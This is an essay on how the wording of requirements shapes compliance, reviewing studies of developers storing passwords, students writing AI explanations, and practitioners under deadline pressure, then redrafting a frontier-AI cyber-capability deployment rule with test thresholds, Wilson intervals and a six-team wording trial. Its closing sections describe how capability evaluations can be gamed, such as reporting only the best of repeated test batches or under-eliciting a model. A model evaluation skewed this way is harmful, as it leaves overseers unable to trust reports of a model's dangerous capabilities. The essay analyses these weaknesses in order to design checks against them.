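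Many of the students whose code was insecure said they would have done better for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers for what looked like an ordinary job. The instruction to store passwords securely again made a statistically significant difference, while paying €200 instead of €100 did not. Some freelancers said they would have stored passwords securely without being told to, but the first code they submitted was insecure. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) told freelancers that they were taking part in a study. Of the 22 who received the instruction, 15 submitted secure code, compared with 5 of the 21 who did not receive it.

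All of these studies compared a vague word with no mention of security. "Securely" specifies no method or limit, but it was enough to make most of the students try to write something secure.

### What developers did with the word "securely"

In the 2017 study, Naiakshina and colleagues scored each student's code out of 7, with points for hashing, salting, the length of the hash and other features. They treated 6 as industry best practice. The scores of the ten students with the instruction varied widely: 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5.5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. One of the students who scored 0 gave laziness as the reason.

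Some students thought security meant making users choose long passwords, or encrypting the connection between the user and the website. Both are sensible precautions, but neither protects a stolen database. The student who scored 1 had used MD5, an old hash function that attackers can compute extremely fast. He said that "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure," but he had not added a salt.

Freelancers made similar mistakes. Several used Base64, an encoding that looks scrambled but that anyone can reverse. Others treated encryption and hashing as the same thing. In a pilot for the 2019 study, a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords as plain text. The researchers asked for secure storage, and 38 hours later the freelancer sent code that encrypted the passwords, so anyone who obtained the key could recover them all.

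An exact instruction might have prevented some of this, but no group in these studies received one. The researchers' scoring scale lists what the code should do and could have served as that instruction, but they used it only for grading. The closest evidence comes from Spring. Three of the four students who scored 6 used its built-in function, including one who couldn't correctly explain hashing or salting. Spring's developers had already made the technical decisions, so that student only had to find the function and call it.

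Exact instructions also go out of date. The scale includes the iteration count, which is how many times the program repeats the hashing to slow attackers down. NIST had recommended at least 1,000 iterations and was raising this to 10,000 around the time of the study. For one common method, the researchers gave half a point for 1,000 and a full point for 10,000. The student who scored 5.5 fell just short of best practice because they had used 1,000. A company that had copied the old figure into its requirements would have accepted the same code.

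Developers might also do better if they had to write the requirement themselves. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write code that stores a password, and randomly chose some of them to write a specification first. The task did not mention security. The developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 on the same seven-point scale, and the others averaged 0.47. Only two developers reached 6, both in the specification group, and more than half of that group scored zero. The comparison is also less clear because 43 of the 77 developers in the other group said they had written a specification anyway. Writing a specification probably helps developers only by reminding them of what they already know.

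### One sentence or a detailed list

The most direct test of policy wording for AI, *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025), concerns explanations. It reports two experiments with 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had already done data science in a job, an internship or research. Each student spent about eight hours on an imaginary device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The students had to write one document about the device in general and another explaining an individual result.

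In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. The short versions had a single sentence from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It called for plain-language documentation, notice that an automated system is in use, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and clear explanations of its results. The long versions added a list of specific duties, such as describing the system's limitations and explaining how to report misuse. Some versions also gave the policy's purpose, which was either to preserve people's dignity or to help them work effectively with AI.

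The differences between the versions had little effect. Students tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it. They rarely named the responsible organization, although all six versions asked for this in their opening sentence. Students given the list described the system's limitations only slightly more often than those without it. The stated purpose made no detectable difference. Nahar and colleagues concluded that the students mostly wrote what they understood and what came naturally to them.

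Many students also claimed to have met requirements that they had plainly not met. Tjaden (2025) gives more detail on these claims in *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, a short paper on the same 124 people, not a second experiment. Of the students with a short policy, 58% claimed that their explanation was effective for the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those with a long one, even though only the long policy asked for evidence of this. Tjaden suggests that students may have overlooked the purpose among the other requirements. It is also possible that students with less to check felt more easily that they had succeeded.

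### Grading students on compliance

In the second experiment, 70 students in another semester all received the detailed list, and their grade depended on whether they complied. Compliance rose for nearly every requirement, but only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse. Some students encouraged readers to report problems without telling them whom to contact.

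The explanations were not much more useful to patients. Nahar and colleagues judged that 87.7% of the explanations of individual results in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second required expertise in machine learning. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the eye image had influenced the result. Grading did seem to help in that more students, especially in the general document, considered how people would use the device in practice. The list may have forced them to, since nobody can describe misuse or a device's limitations without thinking about its users.

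The two experiments differed in more than grading. The second group was a different class, and they knew they were writing for nurses and patients, whereas the first group had to choose their own audience. The policy's opening sentence, which contained the duty to name the responsible organization, was also removed. Compliance with that duty did not rise, which suggests that the second class was not simply more diligent. But knowing the audience could still account for some of the improvement on other requirements.

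The language requirement comes closest to a comparison between a vague and a precise version of the same duty. The short policy asked for "plain language", while the long one also set an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users, which is what American pupils of about 13 can read. The researchers checked this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

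A text that averages 1.5 syllables per word scores at grade 8.0 if its sentences average 15 words, and at grade 9.9 if they average 20. Any student could have checked this before handing in the work, but only four of the explanations of individual results passed, and no student passed on both documents. Grading made no real difference. Almost every student described difficulty writing clearly, and one complained that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems".

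The precise version therefore made failure easy to measure but did not help the students succeed. It was also only a proxy, because a sentence like "The kappa is high" would easily pass the formula but mean nothing to a patient.

The students rarely said they had trouble interpreting the policy. Perhaps its wording was clear enough and they lacked other skills, such as writing for patients. Or they may have missed its gaps, like the students in the study by Massey and colleagues who approved ambiguous paragraphs as ready to build. Nahar and colleagues favor the first possibility and recommend that policymakers suggest concrete techniques, such as interviewing users. They judged the quality of the students' explanations without showing them to patients or nurses, which limits those judgments.

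### A code of ethics

Some organizations rely on broader statements of principle, such as the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on "strong ethical standards", while the others read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

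Everyone then responded to 11 situations, most of which the researchers had adapted from real dilemmas that developers face. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one situation, they could copy company code to a personal hard drive to finish work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had read the code of ethics (84%) chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who had not (also 84%).

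McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any situation in either group. The largest gap was on another question about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. Among 22 comparisons, one gap of that size could easily be due to chance. But an experiment this small could miss a modest real effect, and it measured only what people said they would do.

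Concrete cases may influence people more than principles do. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only while inspectors were testing it. Nineteen students recognized the scandal, and none of them would have written the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing to write it. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who recognized it may have differed in other ways.

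### When ambiguity does little harm

Software companies have always worked from imperfect requirements, often without their projects failing. *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of ambiguity in general, by de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) and by Philippo and colleagues (2013). Both found that it had a negligible effect on later development work. However, few researchers have tested whether faults in requirements have any effect. In an earlier review by Frattini's team, only 18% of the publications on such faults did so.

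Frattini and colleagues ran an experiment on two faults that writing guides warn against. One is the passive voice, as in "data shall be provided", which can leave out who must provide the data. The other is an ambiguous pronoun, as in trucks that treat the roads "before they freeze", where "they" could mean the trucks or the roads.

The 25 participants came from industry and universities. Each turned four one-sentence requirements into diagrams of the things involved and the links between them. One sentence had neither fault, one was in the passive, one had an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both faults. The researchers then built a statistical model that took participants' experience into account, and used it to predict how often each fault would lead to more errors, or fewer, than a clean sentence:

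| Fault in the sentence | More missing links | Fewer missing links | More wrong links | Fewer wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 45.0% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Ambiguous pronoun | 51.2% | 20.2% | 44.6% | 5.2% |
| Both | 49.4% | 22.2% | 31.5% | 6.9% |

In the remaining cases, the number of errors was the same. The passive voice made people leave out somewhat more links but had almost no effect on how many they got wrong. Ambiguous pronouns often led people to connect the wrong things. In an older experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, students similarly misread 20% to 37% of ambiguous pronouns while rewriting requirements in a formal notation.

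Whether the passive voice appears to cause problems depends partly on the statistical method. A conventional significance test on the same 25 people found that it did make them leave more out of their diagrams. An earlier experiment with 15 students had concluded that it increased the number of missing links. But *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024), a reanalysis by Frattini's team, found a smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) combines the three studies and finds a slight negative effect on completeness.

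It makes sense that these faults differ, because readers can often work out from the surrounding text who is supposed to carry out a passive requirement. In a study by Krisch and colleagues, subject experts considered most passive requirements unproblematic for that reason. Readers who misread a pronoun don't see that anything is missing. The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards involved a similar problem, because it was about whether a condition about autonomy in one column also applied to the next.

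The reassuring findings about ordinary software may not carry over to safety. If a team misreads a requirement for an invoicing program, the customer will probably notice the wrong invoices, but a misread requirement for safeguards may go unnoticed until someone attacks the system.

### Noticing, carrying out and checking

One vague word changed how most developers treated passwords, while a detailed list barely changed what students wrote for patients. These results are easier to reconcile once the three possible effects of wording are separated:

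| Versions compared | Noticing the duty | Carrying it out | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security, or "securely" | Large effect | Many tried, with very uneven results | Not tested |
| One-sentence policy, or a detailed list | Little effect | Little effect | Not tested |
| "Strong ethical standards", or the ACM code | No detectable effect on intended choices | Not tested | Not tested |
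| Clear sentence, or a passive one | Not tested | Slight harm | Not tested |
| Clear sentence, or an ambiguous pronoun | Not tested | More wrong links | Not tested |

The word "securely" had so much effect because many of the developers already knew something about protecting passwords but had not thought of doing it. The students who wrote explanations all had a policy in front of them, so a longer one could add less. They struggled mainly with writing for patients, a skill the list required but did not teach. A company should therefore expect a rule to work best when it reminds engineers of something they can already do. If they lack the skill, the company also has to provide training, an expert or a ready-made tool.

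None of these experiments gave some checkers a vague rule and others a precise one, but there are indirect signs that precision helps checkers. When two researchers on Hallett and colleagues' team independently scored all 138 pieces of code on the seven-point scale, their kappa was 0.94. Two raters on Nahar and colleagues' team had kappas between 0.83 and 1 when they used a written guide to look for common problems in 40 explanations. Developers judged their own work less reliably. In the 2017 password study, the students who scored 1 and 2 both believed they had stored the passwords securely.

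The raters were researchers who knew the criteria well, so outside auditors might agree less. Still, written rules also reduced variation between experts who rated vehicle hazards, and the rewritten rules that He and colleagues tested made an AI model's interpretations much more consistent.

Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could give two groups of auditors the same 40 pieces of password code, ask one group whether each piece stores passwords "securely", and have the other apply the seven-point scale. If the second group agreed with one another more often, precise wording would have helped them check the code. The auditors using the scale would also all fail the student who used 1,000 iterations, but their agreement would not show whether 10,000 was the right minimum.

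## Is vague wording the cause, or are incentives and authority?

Almost nobody in those experiments had to delay a launch or persuade a manager. At a company, an engineer may understand what a fairness rule requires and still not do it, because the test would take three weeks and the product manager has allowed two days. If this is the usual problem, engineers can interpret their requirements well enough, but they lack the time and authority to act on them, and nobody rewards them for trying. Clearer wording alone would then hardly change how often they follow the rules.

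Plenty of testimony supports this explanation. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work too little priority. Teams are short of staff, and managers keep software engineers on the main product. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias.

But more than 120 of the papers also report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 100 report that the guidance is too abstract. Since there are only 161 papers, at least 61 must report both low priority and abstract guidance. These counts indicate how often researchers hear each complaint, but they can't measure how much of the problem each one causes.

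### What practitioners say about time and authority

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. All worked on fairness or related aspects of AI products, and the researchers found them through contacts and referrals. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and one interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Interviewees most often described their organizations as acting only under outside pressure. Some got people to listen by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

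The share of volunteers is probably lower now. Deng and colleagues report that more companies have created dedicated roles and some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation. But staffing still lags well behind core AI development.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Coworkers usually welcomed the ethics workers' ideas in principle, but launch dates took priority. Companies also judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, which rarely reflected ethics work. One participant had studied whether a platform should slow down its users' activity to reduce harm. His team had to prove that the company would "lose more money" by doing nothing, and he never saw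 strong enough evidence. Frequent reorganizations made the work harder, and the same man had three bosses during a three-month internship.

Another participant left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to blow the whistle without protection.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that ethics workers made more progress when they could present a problem as a matter of regulation or product quality. They tended to make no progress on other concerns, which is what the title refers to. The study drew on interviews with 26 US-based professionals from eight technology companies, held between February and July 2023. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," said one, whose team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but had to find products to work on. A participant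 in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described a similar frustration with "talking about values in a space that only measures output".

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) make the strongest claim in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*. They interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities, and concluded that all the participants had "ethical awareness without ethical agency". One engineer thought that "all of the concerns are valid" but that "none of them get raised". Companies use governance tools that signal responsibility without providing it, which the paper's full title calls "compliance theatre".

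Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training will not fix this. But one of the five causes they identify is that engineers have to make ethical judgments they aren't trained to make, which suggests that training would help at least somewhat. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) also cites a survey by Evans and Maris in which respondents had particular difficulty translating ethics requirements into design measures. A longer deadline would not necessarily solve this problem of interpretation.

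Interviews are a poor way to choose between the two explanations. Rakova's, Ali's and Ahlawat's teams mostly spoke to people who were trying to get others to do this work. These people can easily see a manager put a launch first, but they may not know whether the engineers understood the request. The answers also depend on what researchers ask. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organizational barriers, and Rakova and colleagues asked about accountability and incentives. When researchers asked about fairness toolkits, participants often described the toolkits as confusing.

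### What a rushed team does with a vague rule

Vague wording and pressure can make each other worse, so it may be a mistake to look for a single cause. Suppose a company's rule is "Test the model for unfair outcomes before release." A team could compare selection rates for men and women using data it already has, which might take an afternoon. Or it could collect data on the applicants the model will judge and compare every combination of race and sex, which might take three weeks. A team with two days will choose the first test and can truthfully report that it followed the rule.

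If the rule specified the second test, the team would have to delay the launch, ask for an exception or break the rule, and someone would have to take responsibility for that decision. Under the vague rule, the team faces the same deadline, but nobody has to admit that the deadline determined how they tested the model.

Vague wording also weakens the position of an engineer who objects. A social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies told Ali and colleagues that neither the law nor the research on fairness was clear. "It's hard to get buy-in when you don't have that clarity," she said. Another participant described recommending fairness toolkits to engineers, who replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. The engineers may have wanted guidance, or only to know the least they could get away with. In either case, a number in the company's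 policy would have allowed the ethics worker to answer them.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He explained, "Each team has its own standards and procedures." If the company's only rule is that products must be fair, a critic can't easily show that a team with its own standards has broken it.

The ethics workers in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had no specific regulation or company policy to enforce, so they depended on product teams willing to involve them, often teams whose members had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. An applied scientist at a company with relatively established practices said that the last few projects had all differed in when the ethics team joined, what it could see and what resources it got. How carefully the company examined a product could therefore depend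 on which team was building it.

Precise wording does not remove the pressure to avoid a burdensome rule, and may only shift it to the decisions the rule still leaves to people's judgment. New York fixed the formula for its hiring audits, but employers could still decide that the law did not cover their software. According to Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic's old promise to pause created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

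### When open wording helps the people who object

Some evidence from privacy law suggests that vague requirements can help practitioners. Rakova and colleagues describe research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that ambiguity about what privacy required could make companies rely on the judgment of their own privacy professionals, which gave those professionals more autonomy and power. Bamberger and Mulligan therefore suggested that legislators could keep privacy laws broad, so that companies would have to work out what the laws meant in their own field.

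Suppose a law requires "reasonable" protection of customer data without listing specific measures. An executive who fears a fine can't tell from the text how much protection is enough, so the executive asks the privacy officer, who can recommend more than the bare minimum. If the law instead lists ten measures, the company's lawyers can confirm that all ten are in place, and a privacy officer who wants an eleventh has a much weaker case.

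This depends on the officer having some standing and the executive having something to fear. Bamberger and Mulligan recommended putting privacy on the board's agenda and building expertise within business units. Rakova's interviews suggest a similar condition. Most participants with official roles in responsible AI liked being able to shape their own jobs. Where nobody clearly had the job, people asked "Whose job is this?" and the work was neglected. Open wording may likewise help an advocate who already has authority but hurt one who has none.

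Other legal scholars are less optimistic about open wording. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which did not make clear what employers had to do. Companies responded by creating procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good faith even when little else had changed. Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, Waldman argues that companies constrain their privacy professionals so tightly that the professionals' work ends up serving corporate surveillance.

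Bamberger and Mulligan's optimism and Waldman's pessimism could both be justified, at different companies. An open rule gives a company's experts room to ask for more if the regulator examines what the company actually did, but the company can meet the same rule with paperwork if the regulator accepts written procedures. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Ali's team, argues that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritize ethics and could protect the employees who work on it. According to Deng and colleagues, even the prospect of regulation can lead companies to fund and staff the work.

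### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the causes by changing the wording while keeping deadlines and rewards the same, by doing the reverse, or by comparing teams that work under one employer's policy but face different pressures.

The password experiments came close to isolating the effect of wording, since the freelancers in both groups did the same job for the same client. But the experiments compared a vague instruction with no instruction, so they don't show what a precise one would have added.

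Two studies partly test the effect of incentives. In one, students followed a detailed policy more closely when their grades depended on it, although the two classes also differed in other ways. In the other, doubling freelancers' pay made no significant difference to how they stored passwords, but they received the money for finishing the job, whether or not the code was secure. A better test of incentives would be to pay a bonus for secure code.

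The closest evidence for the third is the applied scientist's account of uneven projects at one company. This is only one person's account, and the product teams probably differed in skill and interest as well as in time.

The evidence makes it unlikely that either cause explains everything. The analysts who scored software flaws in a survey and the experts who judged web pages for researchers disagreed among themselves, even though they had no product to launch. Many of the analysts also changed their ratings nine months later. Incentives can't easily explain either result. But Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. An auditor's advice about one system is usually more specific than a general principle, so vagueness is unlikely to be the main reason, although some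 of the advice may have been bad.

An experiment that varied both wording and pressure could also show whether they interact. Suppose researchers gave teams either a vague or a precise rule, and either ample time or a launch in two days, with these invented results:

| Share of teams that ran an adequate test | Ample time | Launch in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | 60% | 20% |
| Precise rule | 70% | 60% |

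Precise wording would add 10 percentage points when teams had time and 40 when they did not, perhaps because engineers could point to the text to get a delay. A study of unhurried students would then greatly underestimate its value. But if the figure for a precise rule and a tight deadline were also 20%, better wording would not help teams under pressure, and the company would need to change its deadlines or give someone the power to delay a launch.

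The researchers would have to judge every team's test by the same standard, whichever rule the team received. If they counted only whether teams complied with their own rule, the vague rule could look better because it is easier to satisfy. They could also vary authority separately by letting one member of some teams block the release. Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted a veto like this that other considerations could not override.

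A large company could run much of this experiment while introducing a new policy. It could choose half of its teams at random to receive the precise version first, and record how much time each team had before its launch. Reviewers who don't know which version a team received could assess the tests.

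## Writing a frontier safety requirement and trying it out before adoption

A company can also look for faults in a policy before introducing it, while the wording is easy to change and no launch depends on how the policy is interpreted. The drafters first make the decisions that the wording would otherwise leave to engineers. They then ask several teams to apply the draft separately to the same cases, and rewrite the phrases that the teams interpret differently.

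Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on a frontier safety rule. There is good evidence that competent people apply open wording differently, and some evidence that written decision rules reduce the variation. The drafting steps below and the size and design of the trial are inferences from that evidence.

### The cyber rule before and after

The original rule is "Do not deploy a model with dangerous cyber capability unless adequate safeguards are in place." A first redraft might look like this:

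| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Test each model before anyone outside the team that trains it can use it. Test it again after further training, or after any change that gives it new tools or more computing time per task. |
| Systems and uses covered | This rule covers every model the company trains or adapts, whatever its purpose, and every kind of access, including access for staff and selected customers. |
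| Capability | "Dangerous cyber capability" means the ability to take control of a defended company network without human help. |
| Test and effort | Make two attempts on each of 50 simulated networks that the model has not seen. Use a version that does not refuse, and allow 24 hours per attempt. Beforehand, spend at least two weeks improving its tools and instructions on separate practice networks. |
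| Threshold | The limit is a 20% success rate. A model is below it only if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is below 20%. |
| Inconclusive results | Treat the model as having the capability until a test shows that it is below the limit. Testers may extend the test once, with two attempts on each of 150 new networks, and must count every attempt. |
| Safeguards | Filters may let through at most 10 of 1,000 prepared attack requests. A panel must also conclude, with written reasons, that the remaining risk is acceptable. |
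| Evidence | Keep the exact model version, the logs of all attempts (including abandoned ones) and every change to the test for five years. |
| Decision | The head of safety decides within five working days. An outside reviewer who has seen the same file can block the release. |
| Review | Review this rule every six months, and immediately if a model succeeds in 80% of attempts or an incident reveals a danger that the test missed. |

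The figures are invented, and a company would have to defend each one. The original sentence doesn't imply a limit of 20%, for example. If the drafters don't know a figure yet, they can mark it "to be determined" and state who will determine it and by when, as IEEE advised for software requirements.

A company has to know whether the rule applies before it has any test results. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) points out that capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so they are a poor trigger for duties that begin earlier. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation instead. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The paper calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and treats it as an initial filter for deciding which developers must assess their models more closely.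 The draft uses access as its trigger because a company can make an existing model more dangerous by giving it better tools, without further training.

The words "whatever its purpose" are there because xAI said its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model. The requirement to retest after an increase in computing time would cover a new mode of an existing model, such as Google's Deep Think.

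The row on effort is easy to leave out. Suppose one team runs the model with basic tools and gets a success rate of 14%, while another spends two weeks improving the tools and gets 31%. If the rule specifies only the test, both teams have followed it. If the rule also sets a minimum of two weeks, an auditor can check that testers spent the time, though this doesn't guarantee that they find the model's full ability.

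Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose that audit criteria should let auditors form "an unambiguous opinion" from evidence they can obtain. They say auditors can either run tests themselves or check the records of tests the company ran. They designed their procedure around checking records, partly because auditors may find it hard to judge their own testing impartially. An auditor who works this way needs records of failed and abandoned attempts as well as successful ones. All six researchers work at BABL AI, which carries out such audits, and their proposal draws on that experience.

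### Fourteen successes in 100 attempts

Suppose the model succeeds in 14 of the first 100 attempts. The estimated success rate is 14%, comfortably below the limit. But the model's true rate, meaning the share of a very large number of attempts that would succeed, could be higher, and the testers may have been lucky or unlucky. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, Wilson's method puts the upper end at:

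upper end = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.221

The model therefore passes if the company compares the 14% estimate with the limit, but fails if it compares the upper end of about 22%. A rule that only requires "a success rate below 20%" doesn't specify which figure to use.

Even "the 95% interval" is ambiguous, because it can be calculated in several ways. With 13 successes, the upper end is 21.0% by Wilson's method but 19.6% by the simplest textbook formula, so two careful teams could still reach opposite conclusions.

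The choice of figure has a large effect on which models get through:

| Condition for treating a model as below the limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 14% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate below 20%, 100 attempts (19 successes or fewer) | 94% | 46% |
| Upper end below 20%, 100 attempts (12 successes or fewer) | 34% | Under 3% |
| Upper end below 20%, 400 attempts (64 successes or fewer) | 89% | Under 3% |

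If the company uses the estimate, it will treat a model exactly at the limit as below it nearly half the time. If it uses the upper end with only 100 attempts, it will apply the safeguards to about two thirds of models whose true rate is 14%. More testing largely solves this problem. If the model keeps succeeding at the same rate, reaching 56 successes in 400 attempts, the upper end falls to 17.7% and the company can treat the model as below the limit.

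The company has to set the number of attempts in advance. If it could run ten batches of 100 and report only the best, a model with a true rate of 20% would have about a 23% chance of passing. If the company can extend the test only once and must count every attempt, the chance stays below 5%.

The rule must also specify that the limit applies to each attempt. OpenAI's scoring for its own simulated networks was different, since one success in 16 attempts was enough.

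The interval accounts only for chance. Attempts on the same network will often succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. The extension uses new networks for this reason. No formula can correct for testers who didn't try hard enough, or for simulated networks that look nothing like real ones.

### Six teams apply the draft

The drafters now need to find out whether other people read the table as they do. They could recruit six teams, including engineers who would follow the rule and auditors who would check it. Each team gets the draft and the same 20 case files. Each file describes a model, its planned release, its test results and its safeguards. Some cases should be easy, but about half should be borderline, because teams will agree on easy cases even if the rule is badly worded.

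The teams work without talking to each other. For each case, they answer separately whether the rule applies, whether the model is below the limit, and whether the safeguards are good enough. They then decide whether the company may release the model and mark the words they based that decision on.

If *a* of the *n* teams would allow a release and *b* would not, the share of pairs of teams that agree is:

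agreement = [*a*(*a* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With six teams, the share of pairs that agree on a case is 100% if the teams are unanimous, 67% if they split five to one, 47% if they split four to two, and 40% if they split three to three. Suppose that, of 20 cases, they are unanimous on 13, split five to one on three, four to two on two, and three to three on two. The average agreement is about 84%. If about half of all the verdicts allow a release, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is about 0.67.

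That number depends heavily on the mix of cases, since the drafters could raise it by adding easy ones. The individual splits are more useful, because the drafters can trace each one to a phrase:

| Case | Split | Phrase behind it | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product now runs ten copies of the model at once and picks the best answer | 3 to 3 | "more computing time per task" | Add "in total, across all copies" |
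| The model took over a network after a tester restarted a crashed program | 4 to 2 | "without human help" | Let testers restart software, but not give hints or information about the target |
| The model controlled the main server for ten minutes before the defenses shut it out | 3 to 3 | "take control" | Require administrator access for at least an hour |

Teams sometimes reach different verdicts for reasons unrelated to the wording, such as overlooking a page of the file or making an arithmetic error. The drafters should ask the teams to explain their verdicts to each other afterwards, and leave the text unchanged if a team withdraws its verdict once someone points out its mistake.

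After revising the draft, they need new cases, and preferably new teams. People who have discussed the crashed program will agree about it next time whatever the text says. He and colleagues took a similar precaution with their AI judges. They used one set of 20 difficult conversations for each rule to suggest new wordings and another to choose between them, then measured the result on conversations that they had not used for either purpose. They also set out a general goal for anyone who revises a rule, which is to find the text with the lowest value of:

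greatest disagreement on any case + λ × penalty for undesirable changes

The penalty could grow with the number of edits, and λ sets its weight. The experiments used average disagreement. For a safety rule, there is a good argument for looking at worst-case disagreement too, because one badly worded phrase could let a dangerous model through.

The teams could also agree and all be mistaken. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule matches what its writers intended. The drafters can guard against this by writing down their own verdict on each case before the trial. If all six teams allow a release that the drafters meant to forbid, the text is clear but wrong. Security experts should also review the releases that every team approved and say whether they would be comfortable with them.

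### Precedents for a trial

Medical researchers have done something similar with the "risk of bias" tool from Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Reviewers use the tool to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers rated 109 physical therapy trials without knowing Cochrane's ratings. Their overall verdicts agreed with Cochrane's about as often as chance would give (kappa = 0.02).

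The results for individual questions were much more informative, because they showed where to start revising the tool. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the trial had produced a properly random sequence for assigning patients to treatments, and −0.04 for the catch-all category "other bias".

In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, researchers then tested whether training could improve agreement. They randomly assigned four inexperienced raters, two to minimal training and two to intensive training with standardized instructions. Both pairs rated 56 trials, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of two experienced raters. Depending on the question, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 for the minimally trained pair and from 0.41 to 0.90 for the intensively trained pair. With only two people in each group, one unusually careful rater could account for much of the difference.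 In the study's protocol, the team suggests that setting decision rules in advance and training raters intensively may explain the good agreement in its earlier work. A company that tries out a rule on teams it has trained should therefore expect less agreement from readers who have only the text.

A major revision of Cochrane's tool, available since 2019, breaks each judgment into smaller "signaling" questions and uses algorithms to help combine the answers. Users still report difficulties, according to *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*. It cites an examination of 208 published reviews in which researchers could not assess whether 34% had followed the guidance, in some cases because the reviewers had used the old tool despite stating otherwise. So a revised rule needs a version number, and reviewers should record which version they applied.

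Regulators could try out legal requirements in the supervised sandboxes that the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe how the European AI Office and a board of national representatives can gather the results and advise the Commission, which can then clarify the rules. But regulators can't measure agreement if each company brings a different system, which was also the problem with the observed sessions with the AI Act classification tool. They would have to give several participants the same case.

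### When a precise test is worth the cost

All this is a lot of work for one rule. Legal scholars have long studied when such work pays off, and they distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes the required behavior in advance, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A standard in this sense leaves the details until someone applies it, as in "drive at a reasonable speed". (It has nothing to do with technical standards such as those of ISO.)

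In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for judges to apply afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

Suppose the simulated networks cost $2 million to build and each model then costs $50,000 to test. With the original sentence, the company would spend almost nothing on drafting but $300,000 per model on experts to debate what "dangerous" means. The precise rule becomes cheaper after eight models. But if models improve so fast that the test is too easy after five, the company will have spent $2.25 million instead of $1.5 million and will need to build a harder one. The precise rule might still be worth the extra money because outsiders can check it.

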